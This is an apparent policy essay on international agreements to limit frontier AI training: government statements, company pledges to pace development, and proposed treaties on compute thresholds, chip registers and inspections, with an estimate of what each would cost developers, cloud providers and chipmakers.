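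Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne doesn't mention one.

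China's official account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even by Bessent's account, the understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit how companies train it. In the same interview, Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

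Governments have partly accepted the request that burdens developers least, and have begun to discuss another, sharing testing methods. They have not agreed to any measure that would verify or slow a training run. Trump's opposition makes the developers' calls to pace AI development harder to interpret, because a company risks little by asking for international restraint while its home government is ruling it out.

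### Whether the race is a choice

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke at the same Council meeting as Altman and Amodei. He told governments not to accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices" the companies had made. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company".

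Developers have slowed down alone, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that no company can. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had done so and would again. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model to make future ones more capable.

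These steps are small and hard to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks development should stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the delay, but it also supports part of Amodei's case for coordination, because a rival can't respond to restraint it can't observe. Placing outside evaluators in each company could partly solve this problem without waiting for a treaty.

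A developer that slows down can't make the others do the same, and it loses ground if they don't. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. If Anthropic stopped for a year and OpenAI carried on, the most capable model might arrive only slightly later, from a different company.

Bengio is still right that the companies helped create the conditions they now describe as a trap. In 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House for relief from state laws, and Bessent now cites the same competition as a reason to keep the lead. There are also only a few companies at the frontier, so they could agree on some limits among themselves, although antitrust law makes this risky without government help.

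Bengio and the two chief executives all want governments to set rules. They differ more on how much blame and responsibility the companies bear until then. The danger of falling behind is a reasonable argument for asking rivals to slow down at the same time, but a much weaker excuse for opposing rules that would bind every company or refusing inspections that would let each company see what the others were doing.

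## What a compute agreement would require of developers, and whom it would divide

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for international oversight but not for a binding limit on training compute. Researchers outside the companies have drafted agreements that go further. One would let governments pause a risky model, another would make access to chips depend on national regulation, and a third would ban large training runs. Their provisions would burden developers, cloud providers and chipmakers in different ways, so the industry would probably split over most of them.

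### Oversight with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but would have to stop if a government AI safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, judged the risk unacceptable. The institutes would test a model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used.

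The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is much stricter than OpenAI's June 2026 plan for compulsory tests that could not block a model, and closer to Amodei's November proposal, which would let an agency block training. Ideally, they would have the treaty cover military models too, and they think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

The treaty sets no compute threshold and leaves the number to the institutes, which could lower it as algorithms improved. A company therefore couldn't tell from the treaty whether its next model would be covered. It would have good reason to lobby the institutes over the number and over which operations count toward it, and fewer people would notice that lobbying than a fight over a bill.

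### Chips in return for regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes national rules that would require a developer to notify its government before a very large training run, and might later require approval for it. An international agency would check whether each country's rules met common standards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not certified. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

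The threat could work because chips go out of date quickly. A country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years, so it would need to stay certified. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, so a small group of governments could run the scheme.

Belfield wrote in September 2024, before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The United States now has no comprehensive federal rules for an agency to certify, so it might not qualify if the scheme began today, even though it has most of the leading developers.

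Belfield expected the agency's members to be American allies, without China, although China could regain access to chips by accepting the safeguards. American developers would have little reason to dislike that version, because their Chinese rivals would pay more for compute and they themselves would follow rules that the American government might have imposed anyway.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

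*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest design. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction.

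That ceiling is one hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws and one tenth of the EU's. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full rated speed would reach it in under three hours and would reach 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. The ceiling would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. This would apply in every member country, so if France joined, Mistral would need permission from the United States and China, where its main competitors are based, to train a fairly small model in France.

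Companies could keep running their existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train each one further. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Other researchers also propose low thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues review four proposals that would start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. All four proposed thresholds are below the American one, so legislators and the researchers who draft treaties disagree widely about what counts as a large training run.

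To enforce the ban, Scher and colleagues would require any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller sets are a minor risk at present.

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed compute ceiling ineffective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 in a little over four years. At the fastest rate, the same drop would take less than fourteen months. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. A leading developer might object to these restrictions as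 much as to the ceiling, because its methods are a large part of its advantage over rivals that can buy the same chips.

### What each provision would cost

The predictions of support and opposition here are inferences from each company's business and past lobbying.

Reporting a planned training run would take a developer little work, since it can estimate the compute before the run starts. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably accept a reporting requirement if the reports stayed confidential, although neither included one in its plan for national rules. Reporting is riskier for cloud providers, because some customers won't want a government to know how much compute they use. Amazon and Microsoft would probably ask to report only the largest jobs.

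Developers already expect audits, because Illinois will require them from 2028. Multinational developers might gain from an agreement if governments accepted one another's test results, as Google requested in 2025. Agreeing on what happens after a bad result would be harder. Amodei's November proposal suggests that Anthropic would accept a power to stop training, at least if it also applied to its rivals. OpenAI has not gone that far. Meta and xAI have been more reluctant to accept outside rules, so they would probably object.

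A chip register would record who held each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia would have to tell officials who its customers were, and the cloud providers how much capacity they had. Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moved a chip, which would delay deliveries. Anthropic sells no chips and would probably support a register. Nvidia would probably resist one unless the register opened markets that are now closed.

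Anthropic and Nvidia would probably also disagree about location checks, as they do over the current chip bills. A simple check would require some engineering work from Nvidia and reduce its sales to buyers who planned to move the chips. Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop working unless they keep receiving a signed certificate. Foreign customers would then have to trust another government not to switch off their data centres, and some would refuse after losing Fable 5 without warning in June. Cloud providers with foreign customers would probably accept location checks and oppose remote shutdown.

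Inspections would fall mainly on whoever ran the data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared jobs to check whether the operator had described them truthfully. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model, so a cloud provider could no longer rent those chips out for large training runs.

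Developers would worry more about theft. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, but they would probably resist admitting Chinese officials.

Nearly the whole industry would probably oppose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, though some companies would lose less than others. The ban would preserve the lead of whichever developer had the best model when it began, and would stop competitors that were spending heavily from catching up.

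Nvidia could regain the Chinese market if China joined, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between member states. But the research restrictions would stop it from designing better AI chips, and the coalition could limit its production. Anthropic would lose the controls on chip sales to China that it has campaigned for, although exports of chipmaking equipment would still need American and Chinese consent.

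| Provision | Cost to developers | Cost to cloud providers | Cost to chipmakers | Likely positions (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large runs | Low, if confidential | Moderate: must report on customers | Almost none | OpenAI and Anthropic accept; cloud providers want narrow rules |
| Audits | Low; high if auditors can force a pause | Low | Almost none | Wide acceptance of audits; division over the pause |
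| Chip registration | Low unless they own chips | Moderate: reveals capacity | Moderate: reveals customers, delays sales | Anthropic for; Nvidia against unless it gains markets |
| Location checks | Low; higher for those with data centres abroad | Low; high with remote shutdown | Moderate: new features, some lost sales | Anthropic for; Nvidia against; cloud providers against shutdown |
| Data-centre inspection | High if secrets leak | High: access, disruption, customers' privacy | Low | Developers prefer private evaluators to foreign officials |
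| Training ban at 10^24 FLOP | Very high, above all for those catching up | High: lost training business | High, partly offset if China reopens | Nearly all against |

### Governments that promote and inspect

An inspector has to be willing to find fault with its own country's companies. The US Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and also chooses which companies get help from the American AI Exports Program. Under the conditional treaty, CAISI would presumably decide whether an American model was too dangerous to continue, while officials in the same department promoted its developer abroad. Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt its findings. American negotiators could likewise doubt Chinese testers assessing a developer with state investors. French testers could face the same objection, because France's state investment bank owns part of Mistral.

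Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could inspect data centres to reduce suspicion between states, but leave each state to enforce pauses on its own developers. Scher and colleagues rely more on rivalry, since American and Chinese officials would check each other and both governments would keep using satellites and spies.

Under their draft, however, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own companies, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. A government that treated its developers' success as a national interest would be tempted to do so. The other government could then respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes, all of which the draft allows.

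### What the companies know

Under an agreement, inspectors would mostly check companies' statements about their own chips and training runs. If a developer under-reported a run on rented chips, the cloud provider's records could reveal this. Google can train Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, so no other company would have records to compare with its report. Inspectors would therefore need to check developers that own their data centres more closely than those that rent.

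This knowledge could give companies bargaining power, because they could block what Putnam calls ratification by refusing to cooperate. Developers could also offer to help design the inspections, as American chemical companies did. They could then favour methods that missed what they most wanted to keep private, and governments would need their own experts to notice this.

Employees could be another source of information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Their draft would cancel any contract term that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers asylum.

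Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the things that could stop governments from restraining AI in future, partly because it would worsen the problem of states refusing international verification. He thinks that influence could be reversed, but that chips would be difficult to track again once they had spread widely. On that view, governments should start tracking chips before they decide how strict an agreement should be.

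### State laws, preemption and the Senate

Governments can harmonise only the rules they already have, and harmonising the American state laws would mostly produce an agreement to publish safety plans and report incidents. Under those laws, no authority learns where chips are or whether a training run has started. A developer can also train at any level between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP without crossing a threshold. By keeping national rules this light, developers reduce what negotiators can offer, even if they never lobby against an international agreement.

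Stronger national rules could serve several kinds of agreement. Barnett argues that a government needs much the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. A country could therefore build the ability to verify training runs before deciding whether it wants a ban.

Preempting state rules could help or hinder a compute agreement, depending on what replaces them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules, but it would also provide a register of developers, licensed verifiers and an emergency power that the American government could use to carry out an agreement. A federal law that displaced state rules and put little in their place would leave the government with less to work with than it has now. A treaty wouldn't need preemption in advance, because the treaty and the federal law implementing it would override conflicting state law.

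The law implementing the agreement would give developers another chance to lobby after the Senate votes. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress implemented with a separate act in 1998. Congress might also have to pay compensation if the government took privately owned chips.

Senators could object to how easily the ban might change. The head of the coalition's technical body could immediately lower the 10^24 ceiling for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, and the American and Chinese governments could then keep the lower ceiling without another Senate vote. A developer could oppose the treaty on those grounds without having to defend large training runs. Writing a permanent number into the treaty would answer the objection, but the ceiling would then become less effective every year as algorithms improved.

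Belfield's scheme could begin without a treaty, because the United States and its allies could attach conditions to the export controls they already have. A later president could remove those conditions just as easily, the way the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Possible remedies

Access to chips is the most practical inducement, especially for countries that want large data centres but make no advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, and that countries left out may find the arrangement as unfair as the nuclear one. The main objection is that chip access gives the least leverage over the two countries that matter most, because the United States is unlikely to deny chips to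 its own companies and China is building its own supply.

The US government could put more pressure on its own developers by offering the American AI Exports Program's help abroad only to companies that accept inspection of their training runs at home. A developer with enough foreign demand could do without that help, so the condition would work best on companies that need government permission or finance for projects abroad.

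If an agreement took effect in rival countries on the same day, it would reassure developers who fear that foreign competitors will escape the rules. Scher and colleagues count several deadlines from the day their agreement takes effect but don't specify which countries must ratify it first. A clause could bind the United States and China on the same day, but either country could then stop the agreement by delaying ratification, so developers would need to hold up only one government to avoid the rules everywhere. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and was still not in force 25 years later.

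A fixed starting date could also lead developers to rush to finish their largest training runs, because models trained before the ban would stay legal. Governments could freeze large runs when they signed the agreement, but they would then be imposing the limit before their legislatures had approved it.

Confidential inspection would reduce companies' fear of losing secrets. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data away from a training site and let the inspected country approve the members of any team sent to a suspected secret site. Belfield would have inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. He notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, so industry cooperation is far from certain.

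Inspectors can't confirm that a developer avoided banned training methods without learning which methods it used. They could count the operations in a training run while learning much less. Confidentiality is therefore more realistic under an agreement that only limits compute than under one that also restricts research.

Governments could also require companies to disclose whether they supported or opposed the agreement, which American filings now omit, and any help they wanted abroad. Senators could then compare a developer's public calls for restraint with its private requests before voting. But Chinese developers file no public reports, so Beijing would learn which limits American companies could tolerate, and Washington would learn little in return. Publishing the filings between the signing and the Senate vote would avoid most of that disadvantage.
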